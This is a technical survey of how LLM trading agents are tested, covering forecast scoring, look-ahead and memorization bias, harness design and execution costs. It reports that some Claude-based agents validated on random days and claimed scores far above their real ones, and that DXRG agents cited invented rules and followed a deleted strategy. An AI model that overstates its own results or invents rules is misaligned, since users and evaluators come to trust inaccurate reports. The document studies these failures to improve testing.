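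Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also compare each agent with the market. Their Alpha Score, which is unrelated to alpha in investment returns, is the Brier score of the market price minus that of the agent. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance of an event and the agent forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12. If it doesn't, the agent scores 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. The agent's average score is positive only if the true chance is above 70%, halfway between the two forecasts. An agent that repeats the market price scores zero.

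Forecast scores can also show why an agent did badly. Suppose half of all events happen, and one agent always forecasts 50%. Its average Brier score is 0.25. A second agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones but is overconfident: it forecasts 90% for events that happen 70% of the time and 10% for events that happen 30% of the time. Its average is also 0.25. The first agent's forecasts contain no information about individual events, while the second's are informative and would score better if they were less extreme. The agents' profits might not reveal this difference.

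The design lets anyone register an agent, so a developer could enter 20 copies under different names and advertise only the best one. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that nobody can selectively report an agent's record, but this applies to each registered agent, not to everything a developer has tried. They run the system and argue that the verified records it provides have commercial value, so they have an interest in this claim. Their paper contains only simulated scores, so it provides no evidence about how well current models forecast.

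Feedback is slower in prediction markets than in other markets, because a forecast has no final score until its event is settled. Detecting a small edge also takes many forecasts, about 350 by one calculation for an edge of 0.02. But questions on unrelated topics provide much more independent evidence than six cryptocurrencies whose prices move together.

Testers who mainly want to know whether a model judges future events well should start with forecasts. They still need real or simulated trades to find out whether the model bets sensible amounts, controls its costs and follows its limits. The same agent can do both by stating a probability before each order. Hyperliquid now lists event contracts as well, and charges a fee only when a trader closes a position or the contract settles.

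### Trading in public

During Alpha Arena, anyone could see every trade and position (techntrek, 2025). Nof1's website also published the models' prompts and replies, which included the price at which each model planned to exit. An agent's competitors don't normally know this, so publishing it can change the test.

Some viewers may copy the agent. If many buy just after it does, they push the price up and make its trade look better than it was. They may also rush to sell when it sells. Other viewers could trade against it. Someone who knew that Claude would sell its Bitcoin at $106,361 could try to push the price down to that level and buy from it cheaply.

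This was hardly a danger for Claude. According to the market data in its prompt, traders held about 25,459 Bitcoin in open contracts on Hyperliquid, worth some $2.7 billion. Claude's 0.62 Bitcoin was about 0.002% of that, too small a target for anyone to spend millions moving the price. The danger is greater in thin markets. On Saturday, October 18, 2025, trading in trade[XYZ]'s stock index contract came to only $5.16 million, according to Blockworks Research's *Weekends are for trading*. A position of Claude's size, about $67,000, would have been 1.3% of that day's trading.

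People also bet on the contest itself through Polymarket, which had markets on which AI model would win, which would lose the most, and whether any would reach $50,000. On October 31, traders gave Grok a 1% chance of finishing last. Ross estimated about 9% using a simple model, so he bet one dollar that Grok would finish last, and he lost the bet.

Bets on a contest's outcome give outsiders a reason to interfere if they can win more on Polymarket than it costs to move an agent's result. They also let the organizers' staff profit from inside knowledge, such as a coming change to the prompt. There is no sign that either happened in Alpha Arena, but organizers should ban their staff from betting. Alpha Arena's agents received no news, so they couldn't read about the odds or their rivals' positions. An agent with web search could read about both, so its harness should block pages about the contest.

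Testers who want to measure skill can avoid most of these problems by publishing their logs after the test. As in Foresight Arena, they can release a hash of each day's log immediately, so that readers can later check that they haven't edited the log. On Hyperliquid they must also keep the account's address secret until the test ends, because anyone who has it can follow the trades. Publishing later would have lost Nof1 its live audience, which it wanted partly because viewers help find flaws in the models and in the contest.

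## Running a historical test without leaking the future

Look-ahead bias means letting an agent use information that didn't exist when it made its decision. In a backtest, it usually comes from one of four mistakes: matching news to prices by date alone, testing on a period covered by the model's training data, choosing stocks because they later did well, or validating a prediction model on randomly chosen days.

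### Evening news at afternoon prices

US stock exchanges close at 4 p.m. New York time, and companies often publish their results after that. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so they pair a headline from 4:05 p.m. with the 4 p.m. price. Suppose a stock closes at $100, the company reports strong earnings at 4:05, and the stock opens the next morning at $104 and closes at $103.80. The backtest buys at $100 and records a gain of 3.8%. A real trader who reacted to the headline the next morning would have bought at $104 and lost 0.2%.

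Wang measured this error on 2026 data from rta-bench-1, the benchmark used for the 91 runs described earlier. The test used a simple rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports an earnings beat or a raised outlook, and sells it short after an earnings miss or a lowered outlook.

| Average result per trade | News matched by date, traded from close to close | News shown at its publication time, traded from the next open |
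|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 basis points | −6.7 basis points |
| Trades on the 178 headlines from after the close | +103.0 basis points | −8.3 basis points |

Trades on after-close headlines earned more than the whole strategy, so the other trades combined lost money even with the error in place.

To avoid leaking the future, rta-bench-1 shows the agent only items published before the close on the day of each decision, and it fills orders at the next day's open. If an item has a date but no time, the harness treats it as published at the end of that day, so a missing time delays the news instead of revealing it early.

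The fill price seems to matter most. In another experiment, Wang let agents read the evening's headlines too early but still filled their orders at the next open. Their returns didn't measurably improve, because the opening price already reflected the news. Their maximum drawdown grew by 2.0 percentage points, so a leak doesn't always make an agent look better.

Filtering data by publication time can still leak future information. Xia and colleagues point out that a trading system may receive an item some time after its official timestamp, and that companies later revise some documents. An archive that keeps only the final version may show the agent a corrected figure that nobody had at the time.

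### What the model remembers

Correct timestamps don't prevent leakage if the model learned the outcome in training. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was only 0.25, which is within the margin of error of zero. For 2022, the correlation was also fairly high for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52), but not for the small model Llama 3.2 3B (0.06).

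Remembering a period doesn't always make an agent better at trading it. Luna's forecasts were no better when Wang showed it the companies' real names. Across 43 pairs of runs with and without names, the agents that saw the names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they were also more exposed to the market.

In a follow-up study, *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) found a case where an agent did profit from memory. Agents bet on how 598 earnings announcements would move the company's stock. On announcements before its training cutoff, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points per announcement when it saw the company's name and 1.4 when it didn't. After the cutoff, it lost 25.5 basis points per announcement with the name visible.

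Luna took the same test with only the ticker and the dates. It predicted the direction correctly for 57.9% of all announcements, while no agent that read the headlines and other data got more than 54.5% right. Luna's accuracy was 59.2% on announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% on those after. With only 137 announcements after the cutoff, that drop could be due to chance, but the accuracy before the cutoff was clearly better than a coin toss.

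Memory probably helped here because each bet concerned one dated event, and later articles reported how the stock reacted. A weekly choice among 56 stocks doesn't resemble anything in the model's training data.

### Hiding names and testing after the cutoff

A blind run hides which stocks and period the agent is trading. In rta-bench-1, tickers become codes such as S01, dates become day numbers, and every price series starts at 100. The harness also masks companies, well-known people and products in the headlines. Wang scanned 4,830 blind prompts in the follow-up study and found no remaining tickers, company names or dates.

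A model may still recognize the period from the prices, since a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days looks a lot like early 2020. Blind runs also remove knowledge that an agent could legitimately use, such as what a company sells. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wu and colleagues which found that this loss of information can do more harm than the bias that blinding is meant to prevent.

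The other option is to test only on data from after the model's training cutoff. This relies on the developer's stated cutoff being accurate, and it leaves little data. Wang's follow-up had 75 announcements from July 2026 on, after the cutoff of every model tested. One of the 34 agent variants made a statistically significant profit, about as many as chance alone would produce.

A drop in profit after the cutoff doesn't prove that the earlier profit came from memory, because the market also changed, as Xu and colleagues note. A better test is to run the agent with and without names in both periods. Seeing the names raised the Gemini agent's profit by 30.3 basis points per announcement before the cutoff and lowered it by 22.0 after. A change in the market would affect both versions, so this reversal is stronger evidence of memory than the named version's losses alone.

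Researchers disagree about how large the problem is. According to Wang, *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that the backtested profits of financial agents vanish after the model's cutoff. Roy and colleagues report that a study by Benhenda found that a DeepSeek model's returns fell by about 22 percentage points. But Roy and colleagues also describe work by He and colleagues, who trained models only on text from before each test date. These models predicted next-day returns from news about as profitably as a much larger ordinary model, so He and colleagues concluded that the bias was modest in that task. Testers should therefore measure the effect in their own setup.

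### Subtracting the memory from the answer

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, try to remove the memory while the model is writing its answer. A language model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Their method, FINCAD, computes these scores twice, once from the normal prompt and once from a prompt that contains no market data and pushes the model to recall what happened. It then combines them:

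corrected score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the normal prompt gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which means a 73% chance of "buy" if these are the only options. From memory alone, the scores are 3 and 0. With α = 0.5, the corrected score for "buy" is 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and for "sell" it is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Each option now has a 50% chance, because the correction removed a preference for buying that memory alone could explain.

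An optimizer finds a good memory prompt by trying many instructions and keeping the one that makes the model recall the most price movements from 2005 to 2015. The method also sets α separately for each stock and date. It prompts the model to say whether the stock went up or down after that date and measures the model's confidence. α rises if the model is more confident than it usually is about that stock, because it may have memorized the outcome. α stays near zero if the model is equally confident about every date, because it is probably just biased in favor of the company.

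Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on five very large companies. For the most affected model, FINCAD cut the average return in 2010–2020 by 67.1%. It barely changed the three larger models' results for 2025, which came after their training. In a separate comparison of eleven models, FINCAD raised the correlation between the 2010–2020 and 2025 rankings from 0.78 to 0.85. The uncorrected rankings already agreed fairly well, so memory may distort the size of the returns more than the order of the models.

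These results are promising, but nobody knows what the models would have earned without their memories, so a lower return doesn't prove that FINCAD corrected by the right amount. FINCAD also sets its scale partly from the model's confidence on dates after the cutoff, and Li and colleagues didn't test a version with the scale fixed in advance. It needs the model's raw scores, which testers can get from open-weight models but usually not in full from commercial ones.

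Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, propose a similar correction using two small models. They train one on the material to forget and the other on the material to keep, then shift the large model's scores by the difference between the small models' scores. This greatly reduced how often a 27-billion-parameter model recalled company mergers. But if the small models format their answers differently from the large one, the difference can become noise.

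### Why memorization detectors don't settle it

A membership inference test is used to judge whether a text was in a model's training data, typically by measuring how predictable the text is to the model. If such tests worked on financial prompts, a tester could discard the predictions that relied on memorized text and keep the rest.

Roy and colleagues built a filter of this kind and reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 with it in March 2026, but they have since withdrawn that result. They had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own. They had also treated trading dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio roughly 4.5-fold. In the corrected test, dropping the weakest of the seven models worked better than any of the filters.

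The detectors also failed to tell which models had seen a given date in training. Their initial scores reached up to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but these scores mostly reflected which model was being tested, because almost any text is more predictable to some models than to others. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for each model's usual scores, the average results fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

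The detector still seemed to work on one model, TinyLlama, scoring 0.93 over the full period but only 0.38 within three months of the model's cutoff. A real memory detector should do well on texts that close to the cutoff, because those from just before and just after it differ in little except whether the model trained on them.

The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, and detectors might work better on larger ones. For now, a clean result from a detector is weak evidence that a backtest is clean. Asking the model directly, as Wang did, is simpler and takes one call per event. A correct answer can reveal memory, but a wrong one doesn't rule it out, because a different question might have revealed it.

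### Stocks chosen with hindsight

A historical test has survivorship bias if it leaves out companies that failed during the test period. Suppose that over a year, eight of ten stocks gain 10%, one doubles, and one becomes worthless, so the average return is 8%. If a tester draws up the list at the end of the year and leaves out the bankrupt company, the average return of the other nine is 20%. An agent that picks at random from this list will appear to beat the market by 12 percentage points on average.

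The stock list in rta-bench-1 has this problem, as Wang acknowledges, because it contains 56 companies that are large today. An equal-weighted portfolio of these stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. The portfolio beat the fund by 6.2 percentage points in 2022 and trailed it by 0.7 points in 2026. Hindsight would be expected to produce this pattern, because a list made in 2026 reflects which stocks did well after 2020 more than which will do well next. Some of the gap may come from the equal weights, because the index gives larger companies more weight.

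Filters that look reasonable can also introduce hindsight. Xu and colleagues found that FinCon, a 2024 trading system, was limited to stocks with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods. Nobody could have known at the start of the test which companies would get that much coverage. The paper on CryptoTrade, another trading system, cites market values from June 2024 to justify its choice of coins, although some of its tests used 2023 prices.

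The complete fix is to rebuild the list of stocks as it stood on each date. FINSABER, the long backtest in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), does this using the historical members of indexes such as the S&P 500, including companies that later left the exchange. It covers 2000 to 2024 and gives a strategy only the information available before each test window.

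Language-model strategies lost most of their reported advantage in FINSABER. Roy and colleagues report that its developers attribute the earlier gains to survivorship and look-ahead bias. FINSABER doesn't remove the information that models retain from training. That information should have helped them, so the disappointing result is more convincing.

Testers without historical lists can compare the agent with an equal-weight portfolio of the same stocks. In Wang's follow-up, 14 of 88 combinations of news type and holding period seemed to predict returns measured against the S&P 500 fund. Only 4 did when returns were measured against the average of the 56 stocks, about as many as chance would produce.

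### Random validation days

Some agents train their own prediction models before they trade. They set aside some of the data, called the validation set, to estimate how well the model will do on new data. Choosing this set at random works in many fields, but with market data it can leak the answers to the model.

In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) saw agents make this mistake on their own. The three work at Everesteer, which runs a platform and hackathons for such agents. They gave disguised data on futures contracts to agents based on four Claude models and asked them to predict which contracts would do best over the next 20 trading days.

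The 20-day returns for two neighboring days share 19 of their 20 days, and the input data for those days are also almost identical. If day 100 is in the validation set and day 101 is in the training set, the training data practically contain the answer for day 100, so the model can score well just by memorizing neighboring days.

Validating on random days led agents to greatly overestimate their scores. The scores were rank correlations between predictions and outcomes, and real scores on later data were typically only about 0.11 to 0.13. In 26 of the 28 runs that validated on random days, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the real one. In the 115 runs that validated on a later period, claimed scores were typically close to the real ones, with a median difference of −0.009. When the prompt left more of the method open, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose random days in 18 of 35 runs, Claude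 Opus 5.5 in 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 in none.

The fix is to validate on a later period than the training data and leave a gap between the two that is longer than the prediction horizon. Everesteer's own split leaves out 41 trading days between the training data and the first test period. When Everesteer prompted the agents to validate with a gap, no run's reported score was more than 0.049 too high. Testers should also score the agent on data it has never had access to, rather than accept the score it reports.

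A correct split can still give misleading results if the validation period is unusual. In Everesteer's first test period, 96% of the valid runs had a negative score, yet 98% had positive scores in all four of the following years. An agent that relied on that first period alone would have rejected a useful model.

### Checking the harness for leaks

Testers can check for leaks automatically, even in code they believe is correct. After a run on rta-bench-1, the check picks a cut day and replaces every later price and headline with random ones. It then replays the agent's recorded replies, which requires no new model calls, and compares the resulting prompts with the originals. The prompts up to the cut day must be identical, because later data shouldn't have affected them.

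Wang tested the check by planting four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, 48 leaks in all. The check used three cut days per run, placed 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through the period. It caught 36 leaks, and the 12 it missed were all in the 2026 runs.

Each missed leak revealed only the next few hours or the next day, and the agents made decisions only every fifth trading day. Suppose an agent decides at Tuesday's close, and a faulty harness shows it Wednesday's return. If the cut day is Wednesday, the random data start on Thursday, so Wednesday's return is the same in both versions, the prompts match, and the check misses the leak. Moving the cut day to Tuesday makes Wednesday's return random, which changes the prompt, and the check detects the leak.

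None of the three cut days in 2026 happened to be a decision day. When Wang moved the cuts to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unmodified harness. Testers who write their own check should plant a few leaks to make sure it works. Even a perfect check covers only the harness, because replacing the data doesn't change what the model learned in training.

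### What studies report, and what they should

Xia and colleagues examined 80 studies in which agents traded in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Fifty reported splitting their data in time order, 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, and 47 reported transaction costs. Almost all of these were among the 61 studies from their second search, which covered March to September 2026. Of the 19 studies from their first search, only 2 reported a time-ordered split, 1 reported survivorship controls, and 1 reported transaction costs. Newer studies may be more careful, but the totals may also be too high, because Xia and colleagues read the second group only once and call that coding more preliminary.

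Xu and colleagues applied a stricter standard to 18 studies in November 2026. None fully documented the timing of its information, its models' possible memory of the test period, its choice of assets, its costs, or how it selected its settings. Eleven of the 16 studies to which the memory question applied reported nothing about it. Between four and six studies covered at least two separate market periods (the review's text and table disagree on the number). Xu and colleagues chose the studies by hand and didn't rerun them, so their review shows how little readers can verify, but not how wrong the results are.

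A published backtest should contain at least:

- the exact version and training cutoff of every model, with results from before and after the cutoff reported separately
- the rule for when each kind of data becomes visible, the time of each decision, and the price at which orders fill
- the rule that selected the assets, the date of the information it used, and what happens to companies that disappear
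- the dates of the training, validation and final test periods, with the gaps between them
- the results of blind runs, a memory probe and a leak check with planted leaks
- returns before and after costs
- how many prompts, models and settings the testers tried, including the failures

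## Setting up the agent and deciding what is being tested

A trading result reflects both the model and its harness, because a small change to the harness can make the same model behave very differently. While preparing its 21-day contest, DXRG moved one sentence in the agents' prompt, a warning that every trade costs 2.3% in fees, from the eighth paragraph to the first. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of the model's reasoning records that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%, with the same model, wording and market.

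Testers comparing models should keep the harness fixed and swap the model, and testers improving a harness should do the reverse. Someone choosing a finished product can test both together, but shouldn't then credit the result to the model.

### Changing one part at a time

Alpha Arena gave all six models the same harness, instructions and data, but Nof1 switched on the highest reasoning setting for only five of them, leaving out Qwen3-Max. A shared prompt can also favor the model its developers tuned it on. DXRG revised its launch prompt 24 times in about three weeks, for a contest that ran on a single Qwen model. A fairer comparison would give every model the same amount of prompt tuning on earlier data and then freeze the prompts.

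Bencsik and colleagues measured how much the choice of model mattered within one harness. They gave four Claude models ten prompts, ranging from a fully specified method to little more than a request for a high score, and ran each combination five times. They then calculated this share for each prompt:

share due to the model = variation between the models' averages / total variation between runs

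The share was 18% on the most detailed prompt. With four models and 20 runs, chance alone would produce about 16%, so the models were practically indistinguishable. The share was below 50% on seven of the ten prompts.

The three least specific prompts gave the stronger models more room to outperform the weaker ones. The median score, a correlation between predictions and outcomes, ranged from 0.108 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.134 for Fable 5.1. A prompt that dictates the method often hides such differences, but when the prompt asked for a particular machine-learning method, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 still scored almost twice as high as Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5.

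*AlphaCrafter* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the model throughout. The system's specialized agents normally exchange information through program interfaces. When they coordinated through written instructions instead, returns fell and volatility rose. However, the developers were testing their own system, and developers usually spend more time tuning the full version than the stripped-down ones.

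Testers can also reword the prompt without changing its meaning. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), which uses language models to simulate how traders react to European Central Bank press conferences, tried 15 variations. Ten were minor, such as replacing "trading decision" with "investment choice". If a change like that reorders the models, the original ranking is weak evidence of which models trade better.

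### One decision in Alpha Arena

Claude's Bitcoin trade illustrates how much the harness contributes to a decision. At 10:10 a.m. New York time on October 19, 2025, the harness sent Claude a prompt with data on six coins. For Bitcoin, the prompt contained the last ten prices at three-minute intervals, trading volume, the number of open contracts, the funding rate and several technical indicators. One of these was the relative strength index (RSI), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when recent gains outweigh recent losses.

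The prompt also described Claude's account, which held $8,308.94 in available cash and one open position, 5,164 units of the cryptocurrency XRP bought at $2.30 each. The exit plan Claude had written for the position appeared next to it.

Claude first checked the XRP position against that plan and kept it, then reviewed the other coins and chose Bitcoin. In its reasoning, it set aside 40% of the cash, or $3,323. At 20x leverage, that buys about $66,500 worth of Bitcoin, roughly the 0.62 Bitcoin it ordered. The planned exit at $106,361 was $1,621.50 below the current price, so Claude was risking about $1,005, almost a tenth of the account. In its reply, it gave the risk as $997.

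The reply had ten fields, including the size, the leverage, both exit prices and an "invalidation condition", a signal that would cancel the plan. The four-hour RSI stood at 45, and Claude chose a fall below 40 as its condition. The harness only allowed Claude to open a long position, open a short one, hold or close, so Claude couldn't add to a position or sell part of it.

The models didn't see their earlier prompts and replies. Claude could follow its plan only because the harness repeated the plan in every prompt. At 1:54 the next morning, Bitcoin was at $110,857.50, $142.50 below the target. Claude checked its three open positions, noted that the RSI was 58.7, and decided to hold them and let the automatic order take the profit. This was the last of the 443 evaluations before the price crossed the target.

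The harness partly explains this discipline. It repeated the plan about every two minutes, didn't allow partial sales and carried out the final sale itself. Nof1 had added the exit plan and confidence score during prompt tuning because they improved performance. The model also mattered. In trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its plans and closed early more often than the others. Replaying the same situations without the printed plan would help separate the harness's effect from the model's.

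### What small changes to the prompt did

Nof1's early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them as oldest to newest, even though the prompt explained the order. A rise from $100 to $104, listed as 104, 103, 101, 100, would look like a fall to these models. Nof1 fixed the immediate error by listing the oldest price first.

Another early prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. Some models guessed correctly, but others were indecisive until Nof1 clarified the terms. Nof1 doesn't report how often either error occurred, so it isn't clear how much money the errors cost.

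Fees dominated Nof1's early runs because the agents traded too often. To reduce this, Nof1 required exit plans, encouraged fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied position size to the model's stated confidence. Because it changed all of these, we can't tell which one helped. Tying position size to confidence looks like a mistake, because it encouraged larger positions from models that tend to report high confidence, whether or not they trade better. Qwen3-Max usually reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and Nof1 found no apparent connection with their trading results.

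Models also made errors in applying their own plans. A small Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take a profit of 0.5%, but set its target at 4,477.47, only 0.3% higher. It later identified the mismatch, hesitated and held the position. A harness could prevent this error by calculating the target, but the evaluation would then no longer test whether the model can do this arithmetic.

DXRG ran into similar problems before its contest. Users could set an agent's trading activity from 1 to 5, and one version of the prompt gave each level a minimum share of turns on which the agent should do nothing. The model treated these minimums as targets, and agents at level 5 traded on 8.3% of turns, compared with 10.7% at level 3. Removing the numbers restored the intended order, in which agents at higher levels trade more often.

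Agents also justified 57% of their sales with rules that didn't exist, such as "Rule A". Barton and colleagues cut this to 3% by removing law-like wording from the prompt and explaining that earlier decisions weren't binding. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model helped label the agents' reasoning, but labeling mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

### Choosing the data, tools, memory and limits

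Much of the evidence on these choices comes from DXRG's production record, which Barton and colleagues published in September 2026. It covers two fleets of agents. The first was the 3,505 agents in the 21-day contest, whose harness did not change during the contest. The second had 500 to 599 agents, which began trading perpetual futures on Hyperliquid in June, mostly with simulated money. In both fleets, users set five sliders and could add a written strategy.

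More data doesn't necessarily improve results. The agents in Wang's backtest bought the stocks with the most positive news, yet they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines. Removing one input at a time is a good way to find out which ones matter.

The way the harness presents data can matter as much as the data. Agents in DXRG's second fleet saw a list of the three coins with the largest gains, the three with the largest losses and the three with the highest trading volume. They opened 46.5% of their positions in these coins, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. Traders might prefer such coins even without a list, so Barton and colleagues compared coins on either side of the cutoff. Agents chose the third-largest gainer 290 times and the fourth-largest, which wasn't on the list, 160 times. The two were otherwise very similar, so most of this gap probably came from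 the display.

**Tools and web access.** Alpha Arena's agents had no tools. If an agent has web search, the test also measures whether it can find and judge information, which is useful if the finished product will have search. But a tool can add cost without being useful. DXRG's second fleet could consult a research agent, whose recommendations had no measurable value in 120 cases. Testers should also check what each tool returned. In one DXRG test, 14.9% of tool calls failed even though the connection reported success.

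**Memory.** An agent without memory can't learn from its mistakes, but old notes can mislead it. One DXRG agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and still cited that strategy three weeks later. Agents that wrote to memory more often earned less, although losses may have prompted them to write more. Barton and colleagues found that structured records of recent trades, current holdings and active instructions were more useful than searching old text. Testers should give every agent the same starting memory and save each agent's memory after every decision.

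**Decision interval.** Agents that decide every few minutes can react quickly, but they have more chances to overtrade. Results also depend on exactly when the agent decides. DXRG ran pairs of identical agents whose schedules differed by 15 minutes. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other made $21. In another, one made $17 and the other lost $38. Testers should run copies at staggered times so that they don't mistake a lucky schedule for skill.

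**Permitted actions.** Restricting an agent's choices makes a complicated market manageable but also makes the test easier. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, and a single stock can have hundreds of them. In *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents choose from broad categories of expiry date, price level and contract type. A separate program then blocks invalid orders and orders that exceed the account's limits. Testers who use such a filter should report how many orders it rejected, because it can make a careless agent look careful.

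**Position limits.** An agent can ignore a limit in its prompt, but not one enforced in code. DXRG's first fleet of agents had both kinds. The trade-size slider changed only the prompt, but it worked well: agents spent about 2% of their available ether per purchase at the lowest setting and 95% at the highest. The code separately blocked any trade above the user's maximum.

Asking the model to think about risk worked less well. Prompts in the second fleet required agents to state how far the price was from forced liquidation before they opened a position. The agents did so in 45% of cases, but stating the distance didn't change the size of their positions. The exchange simulator liquidated 5.8% of the positions where the agent had stated the distance and 1.2% of the others, probably because the more aggressive agents stated it more often.

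A simple rule in code helped more. Barton and colleagues recalculated the results of 6,400 positions as if the harness had closed each one at a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The average result per position improved by 39 basis points, though the fleet would still have lost money. If the harness closes positions this way, the result no longer shows how well the model chooses when to sell.

The harness also affects which instruction the agent follows when two conflict. In the first fleet, the activity slider limited trading even when the user's written strategy called for more. In the second fleet, which had the same five sliders, the written strategy often overrode the activity slider. Users of the second fleet might have blamed the model for ignoring their settings.

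### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Barton and colleagues conclude that the harness, the system around the model, determined behavior more than anything the model decided in text. They built both harnesses, and their company's business depends on such systems being valuable. The larger problem is that the model hardly varied. The first fleet used only one model, and on one day in July, 86 of the second fleet's 91 active agents used Qwen3.7 Plus. The record is good evidence that the harness matters, but it can't show that the harness matters more than the model.

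DXRG compared models in the same harness by replaying saved situations. Their decisions were equally good on average, but some models were much more consistent than others. When the replay required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of coin or direction in 35% of repeated situations, compared with 90% to 95% for two Qwen models.

Bencsik and colleagues cite Agent Market Arena as evidence that an agent's design matters more than its model. Agent Market Arena combined four agent frameworks with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One framework was a simple single agent, two had different risk styles, and the fourth used memory. From August 1 to September 30, 2025, each combination made daily decisions on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and ether. The organizers found that changing the framework affected returns much more than changing the model.

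Their published returns appear to support this, but much of the effect comes from one framework, HedgeFundAgent. On each asset, it had exactly the same return with all five models: −29.15% on Tesla, 23.70% on BioMarin, −9.09% on Bitcoin and 39.66% on ether. The organizers attribute this to its structure, in which 16 specialized agents report to two managers. But if the returns match to two decimal places, either all five models made practically the same decisions for two months or something other than the model determined the trades.

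The table shows the average gap between two returns on the same asset, calculated from the published results with and without this framework.

| What changed | All four frameworks | Without HedgeFundAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Framework changed, same model | 20.1 points | 13.8 points |
| Model changed, same framework | 7.6 points | 10.2 points |

Without HedgeFundAgent, the framework still mattered somewhat more, but the difference was much smaller. Each combination has only one published result per asset, so both rows include ordinary variation between runs. Four assets over two months can't show that the pattern holds in general, especially since Bitcoin and ether often move together.

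A large gap between frameworks also doesn't mean one trades better. The organizers report that HedgeFundAgent persistently bet on falling prices. That may explain its loss on Tesla, and the same bet might have made money in a different two months. A stronger test would run every combination several times, in several periods, and check whether the same frameworks do best.

### Placing trades or writing a trading program

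A model can also write a program that does the trading. In *AlphaForgeBench*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) gave six models 903 descriptions of trading strategies. For each description, the model wrote a program that reads daily prices and decides whether to invest or hold cash. A backtest then ran the programs on Bitcoin, ether and five US stocks from 2021 through 2025, with a cost of 0.1% per trade.

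The main advantage is that a finished program always makes the same trades on the same data. Zhang and colleagues also had the models trade Bitcoin directly, making one decision a day throughout 2025, and repeated each run five times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, but any two runs of Gemini 3 Pro still chose the same action only 36% to 48% of the time. One run lost nearly half its money while others roughly broke even. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with 88% agreement, but it also chose to hold more than 80% of the time.

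The harness may have caused some of this instability. Zhang and colleagues describe a prompt with 30 days of prices and indicators. They don't mention including the agent's current position or an exit plan, both of which Claude saw in every Alpha Arena prompt. However, they report that adding past actions and minimum holding periods didn't fully stop the models from reversing their trades.

Writing programs tests different skills from trading directly, and these programming tasks didn't all test the same skill. When the description spelled out every rule, the models' average Sharpe ratios fell between 0.53 and 0.56, with DeepSeek V3.2 first. When it gave only a goal, the ratios ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, with Gemini 3 Pro first and DeepSeek last.

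However, Gemini's lead may not reflect better timing, because the programs could only buy or hold cash and most of the assets rose over the five years. Suppose a program invests on a fraction *p* of days, chosen at random. Its average return is proportional to *p* and its volatility to √*p*, so its Sharpe ratio is proportional to √*p*. Dividing the Sharpe ratio by the volatility should give about the same number for every such program, however often it invests.

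The results for the goal-only tasks fit this pattern. The six models' average volatility ranged from 14% to 33% a year, but each model's Sharpe ratio divided by its volatility was between 2.2 and 2.5. Gemini's programs may simply have spent more time invested in a rising market. The models' training data also probably covered most of this period, so it may have included information about which kinds of strategy had worked.

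Testers should choose the format that matches the intended use. A company that wants help designing strategies can have the model write programs and backtest them on data from after its training cutoff. A program with fixed rules can't interpret an unexpected news story, so a company that wants an agent to do this needs to let the model trade directly and repeat the test several times.

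## Charging the agent realistic prices and costs

Many backtests fill every order in full at the latest closing price. On a real exchange, the price an agent gets depends on what other traders are offering at that moment and on how much the agent wants to buy. A test that ignores this can make a losing agent look profitable and change which agent ranks first.

### From order to fill

An exchange keeps a list of open offers called the order book. Suppose the best bid for a stock is $99.95, and traders are offering 100 shares at $100.05, 200 at $100.10 and 300 at $100.20. An agent that wants 400 shares immediately takes all of the first two offers and a third of the last one. It pays $100.11 on average, about 11 basis points more than the $100 midpoint. Half the bid-ask spread accounts for 5 of those basis points. The other 6 are market impact, because the agent's order used up the cheaper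 offers. A simulator that fills the order at $100 leaves out both costs.

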